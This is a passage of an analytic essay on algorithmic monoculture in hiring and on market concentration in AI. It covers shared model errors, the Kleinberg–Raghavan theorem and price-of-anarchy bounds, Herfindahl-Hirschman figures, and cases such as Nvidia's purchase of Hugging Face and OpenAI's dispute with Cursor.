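Researchers have studied shared errors most in hiring. Kathleen Creel, Deborah Hellman, Rishi Bommasani and others have argued that monoculture, where many decision-makers use the same or very similar models, can shut people out of work altogether. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) set out the argument in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* before criticising it. A person rejected by one employer has a fresh chance at the next if employers use different algorithms, but if they all use the same one, they all repeat its mistake about that person. Creel bases her version on contractualism, a moral theory that judges an arrangement by whether anyone could reasonably reject it. She thinks the people shut out could reasonably reject monoculture if a cheap alternative would exclude fewer people, and she suggests firms add some randomness to their screening.

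*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from real applicants. It covers 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all of which used the same vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position then either recommended them or did not. Employers usually rejected those without a recommendation. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4 per cent got no recommendations at all. On average, 41.8 per cent of applications got no recommendation. If each application had carried that risk independently, only about one in 6,000 of these people would have got no recommendations.

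Part of that gap could arise because people who apply for ten jobs differ from other applicants, or choose harder jobs. To test this, Bommasani and colleagues ran every applicant through every model. Each person would have got at least one recommendation, so nobody was unsuitable for every job. But applicants would have had to apply to 25 positions to bring the rate of complete rejection below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

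The study also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies. The pattern of applicants being rejected by every company they applied to was almost exactly what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues take this as a sign that algorithms have changed the labour market. I would expect some difference between the experiment and real hiring even if algorithms had changed nothing, because researchers write the applications for such experiments and try to keep them similar, whereas real applicants vary a lot.

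An average across the whole system can hide problems that individual assessments reveal. Across all positions in the pymetrics data, the models recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants. That is a ratio of 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold below which American guidelines call for scrutiny. But when the researchers examined each position separately, about 10.6 per cent showed a significant disadvantage for Black applicants, with a ratio below 0.8.

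*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) comes closest to showing models that improve individually while the collective result gets worse. The researchers tested ten open language models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. Each model chose which of two invented candidates to call for an interview. The researchers varied only the name and graduation date on one profile, to suggest a different race, gender or age.

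After post-training, the models got better at choosing candidates whose skills and experience suited the job. Their choices also became much more alike, and systemic exclusion, meaning rejection by model after model, rose from 5.6 to 17.3 per cent. Some of this increase results from the models choosing better, because when only one of two candidates can get the interview, ten models that all pick the better one will all reject the other.

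Post-training also made the models 3.6 per cent less likely to call back older applicants, which better judgement doesn't explain. Eight of the ten models moved in that direction. In one family of models, the researchers traced the change to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. The same step brought the largest improvement in matching people to jobs. An audit of any one of these models could detect its bias against older people, but would not show that most of the other models had the same bias.

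### How a better algorithm can leave both firms worse off

Monoculture can also hurt the employers. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that when firms switch to a more accurate shared algorithm, the average quality of the people they hire can fall. This can happen without bias or a sudden shock such as an outage.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but the firms see only an imperfect ranking. Each firm can use its own human evaluator, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm that gives the same ranking to every firm that uses it. The algorithm is more accurate than either human. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

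The proof needs two conditions. One is a "preference for the first position", which concerns two independent rankings of equal accuracy, π and σ. If π₁ and π₂ are the values of the candidates π places first and second, and σ₁ is the value of the candidate σ places first, the condition is E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0. This means that even when the two rankings have different top choices, a ranking's top choice is worth more on average than its runner-up. The firm that hires second therefore has a reason to want its own ranking. If it shares its rival's ranking, its top choice is always gone and it must take the runner-up. With an independent ranking of the same quality, its top choice is often still available.

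The other condition is a "preference for weaker competition". The firm that hires second must do better, on average, when the first firm uses a less accurate ranking. This is plausible because a first firm that makes more mistakes is more likely to leave a good candidate behind.

When both conditions hold, for any level of human accuracy there is some higher level of algorithmic accuracy at which each firm does better by adopting the algorithm, whatever its rival does, but both would do better if neither adopted it.

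To see why, suppose your rival already uses the algorithm and you are deciding whether to adopt it too. If it is only as accurate as your human evaluator, you should keep the human, because of the preference for the first position. If it is nearly perfect, you should adopt it. Expected values change smoothly with accuracy, so at some accuracy in between, both choices must be equally good for you. At that accuracy, two firms that both use the algorithm each get exactly what one would get by keeping its human evaluator while the other used the algorithm.

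But a lone holdout competes against the algorithm, which is a stronger opponent than a human, so by the preference for weaker competition it gets less than it would if both firms used humans. Two adopters therefore also get less than two firms that use humans. If the algorithm becomes very slightly more accurate, a firm whose rival has adopted it strictly prefers to adopt it too, while the shortfall hardly changes. If the rival still uses a human, adopting is clearly better, because the algorithm is more accurate and its errors are independent of the rival's. Both firms therefore adopt, and both end up worse off than if they had both used humans. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

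### A worked example

We can quantify this with the Mallows model, a standard way to describe imperfect rankings. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor below 1, called the dispersion, so a lower dispersion means a more accurate ranking.

In an example with three candidates worth 1, 0.5 and 0, the human evaluators have a dispersion of 0.5 and the algorithm has a dispersion of 0.46. A human evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57.1 per cent of the time, the middle one 28.6 per cent and the worst 14.3 per cent. On average, the human evaluator's top choice is worth 0.714 and the algorithm's is worth 0.736.

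The shared algorithm harms the firm that hires second. If both firms use it, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice, who is worth exactly 0.5 on average because the best and worst candidates are equally likely to be ranked in the middle. If both firms use humans, the second firm's hire is worth 0.527 on average, because its own evaluator sometimes spots a good candidate the other missed. Switching both firms from humans to the algorithm adds 0.022 to the average value of the first hire and takes 0.027 from that of the second.

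Each firm has an even chance of hiring first, so its expected value is the average over the two positions:

| | Rival uses a human | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a human | 0.621 | 0.614 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 0.638 | 0.618 |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. It gets 0.638 instead of 0.621 if the rival doesn't use the algorithm, and 0.618 instead of 0.614 if the rival does. Both firms therefore adopt it and get 0.618 each, less than the 0.621 each would get if neither adopted it.

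The loss is tiny, at 0.0028 per firm, or slightly less than half of one per cent. With these candidates and human evaluators, both firms adopt the algorithm and lose only if its dispersion is in a narrow range, between about 0.450 and 0.468, and the loss is never more than about 0.8 per cent. If the algorithm is more accurate than that, both firms gain from sharing it. If it is less accurate but still better than the humans, one firm would rather keep its human evaluator.

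The best arrangement in the example is for one firm to use the algorithm and the other a human, but neither firm wants to be the one without the algorithm. With this arrangement, their hires are worth 1.253 in total, compared with 1.241 for two humans and 1.236 for two algorithms, so banning the algorithm would not produce the best result either.

Kleinberg and Raghavan report a larger loss, of about 4 per cent, in a different version with three candidates and normally distributed errors. In their example with three firms and four candidates, the drop is only from 0.552 to 0.551. If some hires cost a firm more than they are worth, the proportional loss can be much larger, and total value can go from positive to negative.

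The conditions also fail in some reasonable models. In the Plackett–Luce model, which fills a ranking from the top down by a weighted lottery, an independent ranking is worth no more than a shared one of equal accuracy, so monoculture has no effect. With 15 candidates and a certain distribution of errors, the second firm does better by using the same ranking as its rival. The theorem therefore proves that the harm is possible, but we would need data to know whether it happens in a real market.

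### Does the number of jobs settle the argument?

Manish Raghavan, who proved the theorem with Jon Kleinberg, has since defended monoculture. He and the philosopher Brian Hedden argue that the worry about people being shut out of all work rests on a mistake. If 100 candidates apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without one however the firms choose. A firm that uses the same algorithm as its rivals can't hire the people they have already taken, so it moves down the list and can hire people they rejected.

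Monoculture may still change which ten people miss out. A group, such as people of one race, is not necessarily safer with many algorithms. The algorithms are unlikely to all share the same bias, but Hedden and Raghavan argue that people can lose out without any algorithm placing them near the bottom. A candidate whom every firm ranks second can end up jobless if each firm's favourite is a different person. If we know nothing about the algorithms, every set of ten people is equally likely to miss out under either system. Monoculture is riskier if we know that every available algorithm is extremely biased against some group or other, and diversity is riskier if we know that none is.

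I think Hedden and Raghavan are right about the number of jobs. The 4 per cent in the pymetrics study measures how many people never got past the first screen, not how many stayed unemployed. Critics such as Creel reply that a person whom no human ever considers has lost a real opportunity. Hedden and Raghavan accept that an interview can bring practice or confidence, but they doubt that passing a screen is worth much to someone who never hears about it and doesn't get the job.

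Their argument about groups depends on how little we know, and Bone and colleagues have since added some evidence. They found a moderate bias against older people that most of the models shared. Using a variety of models therefore offers older applicants little protection, because a second or third model will probably have the same bias. But assessing each model individually could still do a lot of good. If auditors found the bias in each model and developers removed it, older applicants would benefit at every firm, whether the firms shared one model or used different ones.

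The argument from fixed numbers also doesn't apply to every use of AI. When every model misses the same patient's cancer, no other patient gains a diagnosis as a result. Likewise, nobody else benefits when no phone can understand someone's voice. Hedden and Raghavan say that lending and university admissions resemble hiring in this respect, and they leave medicine and criminal justice to later work. Most of the tasks that Toups and colleagues studied have no fixed number of places, so this objection doesn't undermine their findings.

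Simulations by Kim and colleagues show how much depends on this assumption. In one, each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for similar jobs. If 20 firms chose independently, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, the figure was around 20 per cent. In another simulation, each firm could fill only one job and each applicant could take only one. When all the firms shared a single model, the applicants it ranked highly could choose between employers, so those who found work got jobs they liked better. But sharing a model was the worst option for firms, which hired fewer of the best applicants. Firms did best with the latest model from each AI company because those models were more accurate, even though they had more errors in common than randomly selected models.

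### Can one algorithm do the work of many?

Independent evaluators have an advantage because together they know more than any one of them. Hedden and Raghavan accept this but argue that a single algorithm could have the same advantage if it combined the separate algorithms into an ensemble. They simulated firms hiring from a pool of 1,000 candidates under three arrangements. A shared ensemble performed best because it averaged every firm's estimate of each candidate, so each decision used all the information. Separate algorithms, which each used only one firm's information, came a close second, and an ordinary shared algorithm came last.

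They take more seriously the objection that monoculture may stop us learning, which they say critics had barely raised. If a good candidate or restaurant makes a poor first impression, an algorithm that always picks what looks best will pass over it from then on, so the mistake will never be corrected. With several separate algorithms, at least one is more likely to try it again. In their simulations of repeated hiring, separate algorithms outperformed an ordinary shared one. But a shared ensemble made better hires than either, and was about as good as separate algorithms at revealing who the best candidates were.

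Relying on ensembles has two problems. First, as Hedden and Raghavan admit, somebody would have to collect the judgements of every firm's evaluators, and the benefit might not justify the effort. Second, averaging cancels errors only if they differ, as they did between firms in the simulations. The majority vote on Colombian law did worse than the best single model, which suggests that simply combining today's language models doesn't always improve on the best one.

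If models share most of their mistakes, combining them in an ensemble helps little, and a market also gains less from having ten suppliers. Hedden and Raghavan make the same point about people, whose errors overlap because of shared culture and prejudices. To find out whether diversity is worth protecting in a particular market, we would have to measure how much the available models differ.

### How large can the loss be?

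Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, studied how much value can be lost when firms choose freely among any number of private and shared rankings. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not the Jon Kleinberg of the 2021 theorem.) In an equilibrium, no firm can gain by changing only its own choice. The "price of anarchy" is the total value of the hires under the best possible set of choices, divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. They proved that this ratio is never more than two, so firms that follow their own interests achieve at least half of the best possible total in any equilibrium.

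The proof compares the hires in the best arrangement with those in the equilibrium. In the equilibrium, other firms have already hired some of the people a firm would hire in the best arrangement before its turn comes. If those people account for at least half of the best total, the equilibrium also contains at least half, because it includes them. Otherwise, more than half of the value lies in people who are still available. Each firm could switch to the ranking it would use in the best arrangement and expect a hire at least as good. No firm gains by switching in an equilibrium, so the firms must already be getting at least that much.

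For the worked example above, the ratio is only about 1.014. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in markets like this one. However, their upper limit allows a loss of up to half of the value, and they constructed a market in which the loss comes close to that. That market is artificial, with an enormous number of worthless candidates and only two good ones.

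The limit of two also depends on no candidate having a negative value, which excludes hires who cost more than they bring in. And it assumes that for any two candidates, given where everyone else stands, a ranking is at least as likely to put them in the right order as in the wrong one. A biased model could break this second assumption, for instance by usually ranking a slightly better older applicant below a younger one. If the right order can be as little as 1 − δ times as likely as the wrong one, the limit rises to 1 + 1/(1 − δ)², which is about 2.6 when δ is 0.2 and 5 when δ is 0.5. With no restriction on the bias, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

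Hedden and Raghavan use a version of this result to argue that markets will correct the worst problems. If every firm relies on the same algorithm, a competitor can easily hire good people the algorithm overlooks. This is a sensible reason to expect losses to be moderate, at least where firms can tell how good their hires are. It is less reassuring for people whom every model fails, because these proofs define welfare as the value of the hires to employers. Welfare by that definition could be high even if the same people repeatedly lost out.

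### What an assessor would need to know

How releasing a model affects the collective result therefore depends on its own accuracy, on which cases the other models get wrong, and on whether one person's loss is another's gain. In hiring, a shared and more accurate model may do little harm overall, and may even help. In medical diagnosis, a model with a slightly lower score could be more valuable than the top-scoring one if it caught cancers that every other model misses.

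Some of this is easy to measure. Benchmarks test many models on the same questions, so the answers used to score each model could also show where the models fail together. Kim and colleagues recommend that leaderboards track these shared failures continuously. An assessor could also calculate one deployment's share by counting the cases that only it gets right and the cases where it fails along with all the others. For Amazon's text system, the assessor would have reported 78 systemic failures fixed and 78 created, along with the better score.

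This is much harder to do for decisions about real people. An employer knows whom it rejected but usually can't see whether every other employer rejected them too. Bommasani and colleagues could follow applicants from one employer to another only because a single vendor had screened them all and agreed to share its records.

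## Can safety assessments detect or limit market concentration?

Market concentration depends on how sales are divided among firms, and a model's test results contain no sales figures. Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100 squared), and a market with very many tiny firms scores close to zero.

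Suppose four developers hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a market for AI models. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which measures concentration by adding the squares of the market shares, is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100, or 3,000. The largest developer then signs a deal to put its model into popular office software, and a year later the shares are 50, 25, 17 and 8 per cent. The index rises to 2,500 + 625 + 289 + 64, or 3,478. No developer changes its model during that year, so every capability evaluation and jailbreak test could give the same results before and after.

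Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index value. In the example, that number falls from 3.3 to 2.9. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two firms' shares, so a merger of the two smallest developers at the start would have raised it by 400. United States agencies call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800.

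### How concentrated are models, cloud and chips?

Models run on cloud computers, the computers contain specialised chips, and chipmakers depend on a few suppliers of their own. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the index for each of these layers:

| Layer | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud platforms | 1,410 | 7.1 |
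| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | 10,000 | 1 |

Judging by these figures, public debate focuses on the wrong end of the supply chain. One firm does nearly 90 per cent of the packaging that joins processors and memory into a working AI chip, and one company makes the chip-printing machines. Akimitsu argues that antitrust law can't reach these suppliers because they are under foreign or state control, which leaves governments with export controls and industrial policy. He also points out that such inputs are a small part of the final cost. A higher price would therefore matter little compared with losing the supply.

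The low score for models is less certain than the high scores for hardware. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), which studies the market for running language models, puts the index at 2,086 in early 2026. OpenAI's 34 per cent share alone adds 1,156 points, about as much as Akimitsu's total for every provider, so the two totals can't describe the same market. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* calls its result "moderately concentrated", which matches the agencies' 2010 guidelines, but the score is above the 1,800 threshold for "highly concentrated" that they adopted in 2023.

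The research institute Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The estimate converts different chips into equivalents of one Nvidia model, the H100. It measures who owns the chips, although much of this capacity is for rent. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their computing power from these five companies.

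OpenAI used about 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half, though their share could grow a lot within a few years. The independent developers rent computing power from the companies that control most of it, and some of those companies build competing models.

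An index of market shares also leaves out financial ties. In a speech in Milan in November 2026, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said that large cloud companies and chipmakers had put more than $100 billion of equity into AI laboratories and cloud start-ups. Asianet Newsable's *Fed's Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger 'Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales'* reports that he called this "circular financing", because the start-ups spend the money on chips or computing power from the companies that invested. In the example above, the index would still be 3,000 if one investor had large stakes in both the developer with 30 per cent of the market and the one with 20 per cent.

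To make such ties visible, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, drew a network of organisations and the relationships between them. They began with 36 model developers, ran monthly web searches from November 2022, and used a language model to extract every supply contract, investment, takeover or partnership mentioned in the documents they found. They identified about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 documents. The map can show a supplier on which many others depend, or a loop in which money returns to its source.

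The map is weaker evidence about size. It shows million-dollar and billion-dollar relationships with the same kind of line, omits private deals, and has the best coverage around the large developers with which the search began. It would still be a better starting point for an inquiry into concentration than a set of system cards, because it records the relationships that give one company power over another.

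### Can rivals still catch up?

High concentration is less worrying if customers can easily leave and new firms can overtake the leaders. There is good evidence that this has happened among model developers. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, the index fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years. OpenAI's share dropped from 65 to 34 per cent, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek went from nothing to 13 per cent in 18 months.

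OpenAI's decline accounts for all of that fall. Its contribution to the index shrank by about 3,070 points, while the other firms' combined contribution rose from roughly 330 to 930. The market went from one dominant firm to a handful of large ones, and the top four still had 81 per cent between them.

Prices have also fallen quickly. Epoch AI found that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance drops by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Fortune (2026) reported in August that developers of open models, which anyone can download, were closing the gap with companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Customers satisfied with last year's best performance therefore have a growing choice of cheap suppliers.

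This helps customers less when they need the best model available now. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Fewer firms may therefore be able to afford to train each new generation. The market for older capabilities could become more competitive while the market for the newest ones becomes less so.

At Yale on 12 November 2026, Barr said that if a few AI firms dominate and receive most of the returns on investment, the wealth of their owners and managers will surge. The Tribune's *Fed Governor Barr warns AI market concentration could widen inequality* reports his concern that large businesses could keep paying for advanced systems while smaller ones lost market share and gained less in productivity. He thought the leaders' advantage might be unprecedented, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr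 Urges Preparation For Possible ‘Serious Short-Term Disruptions’ In Labor Market*.

Barr was describing a possibility. He also said that vigorous competition had so far kept access to AI fairly broad and that smaller businesses could meet many of their needs with less advanced models. He noted that the share of US national income going to workers had reached a record low of 52.8 per cent, but this share started to fall in 2001, long before today's AI companies could have influenced it. If he is right about the danger, the models involved could still be safe to use, because the harm would come from who owns them.

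### What makes AI markets concentrate

Training a model costs about the same however many people use it. Suppose two developers each spend $1 billion on models of equal quality. One has 50 million customers and needs $20 from each to recover the cost, while the other has 5 million and needs $200. The larger developer can undercut its rival and still have money left for the next model. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* offers some support for this, finding that a model that cost 10 per cent more to train was only about 4 per cent more expensive to use. The paper attributes this to providers spreading the cost over more users.

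Efficient model design can offset some of this advantage. The same paper reports a 63-fold gap in training costs and attributes it to a more economical type of model, since the price of computing did not differ significantly for Chinese providers. Ruling out computing prices doesn't establish that the type of model explains the gap, but a newcomer evidently doesn't need to match the leader's spending to win customers.

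A developer also needs chips and a way to reach customers. A company that owns a cloud service can give its own model priority when chips are scarce, and one that sells office software can switch its model on for millions of existing users. Developers without these assets can get access to them through partnerships, often in exchange for equity or a promise to buy computing power.

Acquisitions can bring models, computing power, data and distribution under one owner. SpaceX merged with the AI developer xAI in February 2026. AI Central's *Access Revoked* describes the merger as combining all four in one company, since xAI brought the Colossus supercomputer and the social network X. In August, SpaceX bought the coding tool Cursor for $60 billion, adding a product that many programmers already used.

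### How competition authorities investigate

Competition authorities look for conduct that a safety assessor has no reason to examine. In 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. Kirkwood (2025), in *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power*, lists the authority's three concerns: that firms with essential inputs might withhold them from competitors, that firms with a strong position in other markets might use it to limit customers' choice of model, and that partnerships might reinforce both kinds of power. By December 2025 the authority had taken no formal action, but it had recommended that computing power be considered for investigation under the UK's newer digital-markets law.

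In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission published a 2025 study of partnerships between cloud companies and model developers, including their effect on access to computing power. The Justice Department has spent years investigating Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips. According to Kirkwood, the department suspected Nvidia of penalising buyers who also used other suppliers and giving better supply and prices to those who bought only from Nvidia. France's competition authority raided Nvidia's offices in 2023 and, in a study the following year, raised concerns about the industry's dependence on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. Authorities in the European Union, South Korea and China have also made inquiries.

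These inquiries have produced few results so far, but they address a suitable question. An authority reviewing a merger compares the likely market after the deal with the one that would exist if the firms stayed separate. Safety assessors make the same kind of comparison when they estimate marginal risk, but a merger review covers customers, suppliers and rivals. The authority can also demand internal documents and sales records, and can seek to block the deal or attach conditions.

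A high concentration index does not by itself prove that anything is wrong. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that efficient firms may win a larger share because they are better, so authorities have to find out why concentration rose. They also have to decide which products belong in the same market. If only two AI models can do a task that a customer needs, that customer has two suppliers to choose from, even in a market with a dozen model developers.

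Safety assessments could help with this last problem. Capability evaluations compare what models can do, sometimes in more detail than public benchmarks. If the results showed that only two models could reliably find a certain kind of software flaw, an authority would have reason to treat them as a separate market, where the index could not be below 5,000. It would still need to learn from customers whether they valued the difference and how much they would pay for it. The evaluations would provide evidence about substitutes, which the calculation requires, but they would not measure market shares.

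### Nvidia and Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Hugging Face runs the main website where developers share open models. Nvidia said Hugging Face had more than 18 million users, 3 million models and 500,000 datasets, and that over 200,000 companies used it to find, adapt or deploy AI.

Buying Hugging Face would hardly change the Herfindahl-Hirschman index in any market, because Nvidia mainly sells chips and Hugging Face mainly hosts models, so the purchase would add almost nothing to Nvidia's share of chip sales. The danger is that Nvidia could use the website to favor its own chips. People who download a model need chips to run it, and Fortune pointed out that these are usually Nvidia's. If the website made Nvidia's chips slightly easier to use than a rival's, many developers would probably choose them.

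Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, promised that Hugging Face would stay open to every model builder and that nobody would have to use Nvidia hardware. The promise leaves some room for favouritism. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reports that social media commenters suggested Nvidia could make models run fastest on its own chips without requiring their use. Rival chip designers, who also use the site to test and optimise their hardware, may be reluctant to do so if a competitor owns it.

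Nvidia could also see which models and datasets were becoming popular, as Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) notes. This could help it plan new products before its rivals noticed the demand.

The deal could do good. Nvidia has already published more than 500 models on Hugging Face, and it has the money and engineers to make the service more reliable. Supporters say a stronger Hugging Face would help American open models compete with Chinese ones. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to stay neutral, since developers might leave a site that treated other companies' hardware badly. But they would have to find another site with as many models and users, which gets harder as Hugging Face grows.

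*Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report published by NDTV in October, said the Justice Department was asking whether the deal would let Nvidia capture "a fundamental distribution point for AI", how Nvidia might use the site to harm rivals, and who competed with Hugging Face. Officials had also asked whether Nvidia offered more of its scarce chips to customers who bought Nvidia networking equipment and processors from Groq, a start-up whose technology Nvidia had licensed. The report's sources were anonymous, and an inquiry is not evidence of wrongdoing. Nvidia expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

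A model safety assessment would have found none of this. Testing all 500 of Nvidia's models for dangerous knowledge would not show how the site would treat a competitor's chips. A technical test of the platform itself might work. Testers could run the same models through the site on Nvidia's hardware and on its rivals', before and after the sale, and watch for a growing difference in speed or reliability. A competition authority could make this test a condition of approval. That would be more dependable than the promise in Huang's blog post, especially as Huang had resigned by the middle of November.

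### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a programming tool that lets users choose among models from several developers. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November, the latest date its contract allowed, and would provide no new models before then.

OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains the decision as a matter of trust. OpenAI said that Twitter had broken its contract after Elon Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. The admission concerned distillation, which means training a model on the output of another developer's model. Twitter and xAI now both belong to SpaceX. OpenAI added that the forthcoming Astra gave it a new level of responsibility to ensure that customers followed its terms.

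The decision also hurt a competitor. *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cursor already offered Grok 4.5, which it had built with SpaceX's AI division in July. Withholding an input from a rival is one of the practices that worry the British authority. Anthropic had done something similar. According to AI Central, it restricted the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude in June 2025, when OpenAI was reportedly thinking of buying Windsurf, and cut off OpenAI's own access two months later.

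The cutoff probably would not have seriously damaged competition. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5 per cent of its traffic. He had an interest in making the loss sound small, but programmers had alternatives. They could have connected their own OpenAI accounts or gone through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that Anthropic also promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor.

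The cutoff never happened. OpenAI extended Cursor's access on 12 November, and the two companies announced a new agreement on 2 December. By then SpaceX had renamed the tool Grok Build. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that the tool would offer the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, under stronger protections for the use of OpenAI's models and their output. Neither company gave the financial terms. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats unconfirmed guesses about their motives, such as OpenAI's wish for more revenue before it sells shares to the public.

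An assessment of OpenAI's models would have given the same results in July, when Cursor was independent, as in September, when it belonged to a rival. It could have shown that Astra was dangerous enough for OpenAI to choose its customers carefully. An assessment of this deployment could have examined whether Cursor monitored for misuse and protected its accounts. But neither assessment would have shown whether OpenAI's main aim was to prevent harm, to stop a competitor from copying its models, or to weaken that competitor.

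Under the plan, programmers would have kept access to OpenAI's models inside Cursor through their own accounts, so OpenAI doesn't seem to have thought that the tool itself made ordinary users dangerous. Its complaint was about what SpaceX might do with the models. That is compatible with a safety motive, since a copied model may lack the original's safeguards, but a company that only wanted to protect its investment would make the same complaint. To judge between these motives, an authority would need to see OpenAI's internal messages and check whether OpenAI treated other customers with similar records the same way.

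### The cost of being assessed

Assessments can make a market more concentrated. Suppose a law requires tests and outside reviews that cost $10 million for each new model. That is 0.1% of revenue for a developer with $10 billion in revenue, but 20% for one with $50 million. The smaller developer may give up, sell itself to a larger company, or build its product on another company's model that has already been assessed.

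Lawmakers can avoid much of this burden by exempting small developers or models with modest capabilities, as the EU does with its strictest duties for general-purpose models, though any threshold gives developers an incentive to stay just below it. A developer that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford to test it, so assessment is unlikely to be the main obstacle to competing at the top of the market. The burden would be more serious if governments extended the same requirements to every firm that adapts an existing model.

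Fortune (2026) reported in September that the heads of OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had petitioned the G20 to keep AI regulation to a minimum. Large companies are sometimes accused of favouring regulation because it keeps out competitors, but this petition doesn't fit that accusation neatly. The companies' heads may have thought that the rules would cost them more than they would gain from protection against rivals. Even so, a rule that reduces every firm's profits can still harm the smallest firms most.

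Public money could reduce the disadvantage small developers face. If a government institute ran the basic tests for free, or published them for anyone to use, small developers would not have to create their own. Regulators could also accept one assessment of a shared model for all the firms that build on it, and ask each firm to test only what it had changed. This would save effort, but it would make a large supplier's already assessed model more attractive.

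### Who gets the strongest models?

Finding that a model is dangerous can affect competition more directly than the cost of testing does, because it can lead the developer to restrict access. OpenAI released Astra first to a limited set of business customers, including members of Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme. Most paying users got the general model only days later, but OpenAI kept the advanced cyber functions for a small group. Anthropic similarly requires organisations to apply for Mythos, while offering the public the more heavily safeguarded Fable.

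The safety case for first releasing a model only to vetted organisations is strong when the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. Defenders with early access can repair their software before attackers have an equally good tool. A developer can watch a few hundred vetted organisations much more closely than millions of anonymous users. It can also widen access later if nothing goes wrong, but it can't take back what an attacker has already learned or stolen.

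Restricting such a model harms competition because access is valuable. If only one of two equally skilled security firms gets the model, that firm finds more flaws, wins more contracts and can afford to hire people from the other. The excluded firm can't get access by working harder or paying more, because it needs the developer's approval. If the developer prefers large, well-known customers, it will strengthen companies that were already ahead, which is close to what Barr feared for small businesses.

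A developer may also have a financial stake in the choice if it sells security services itself or owns shares in one of the applicants. Anthropic's commercial terms already prohibit customers from using its models to build competing AI systems, according to AI Central. Such a term may be reasonable, but it shows that developers consider competition as well as danger when deciding what customers may do. Meanwhile, the developer's own staff can use the unrestricted model to improve the next one.

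The two cases are easier to reconcile if deciding what is dangerous is separate from deciding who can have access. Assessors can identify which functions are too dangerous for general release. The developer can then select customers using published criteria, such as secure premises and a record of defensive work, give reasons for every refusal, and allow appeals to somebody outside the company. A competition authority could compare the decisions to see whether the developer's rivals were refused more often than similar applicants.

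Restrictions should also have an end date. The case for limiting Astra's cyber functions depends on their marginal risk. Once other developers offer the same abilities to everyone, or an open model has them, the restriction prevents little harm but still favours the chosen customers. Assessors are well placed to notice this because they already compare new models with existing ones. Repeating the comparison every few months would give an authority a good reason to ask for wider access, and may be the most useful thing assessors can do about concentration.

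### Would fewer developers be easier to oversee?

Some people may conclude that a concentrated market is worth accepting for the sake of safety. Suppose that each frontier developer has an independent 2 per cent chance of making a catastrophic mistake each year. The chance of at least one such mistake in a year is about 18 per cent with ten developers and about 6 per cent with three. With fewer developers, inspectors could also spend more time at each company, and the developers could agree on precautions more easily, although antitrust law limits some such agreements.

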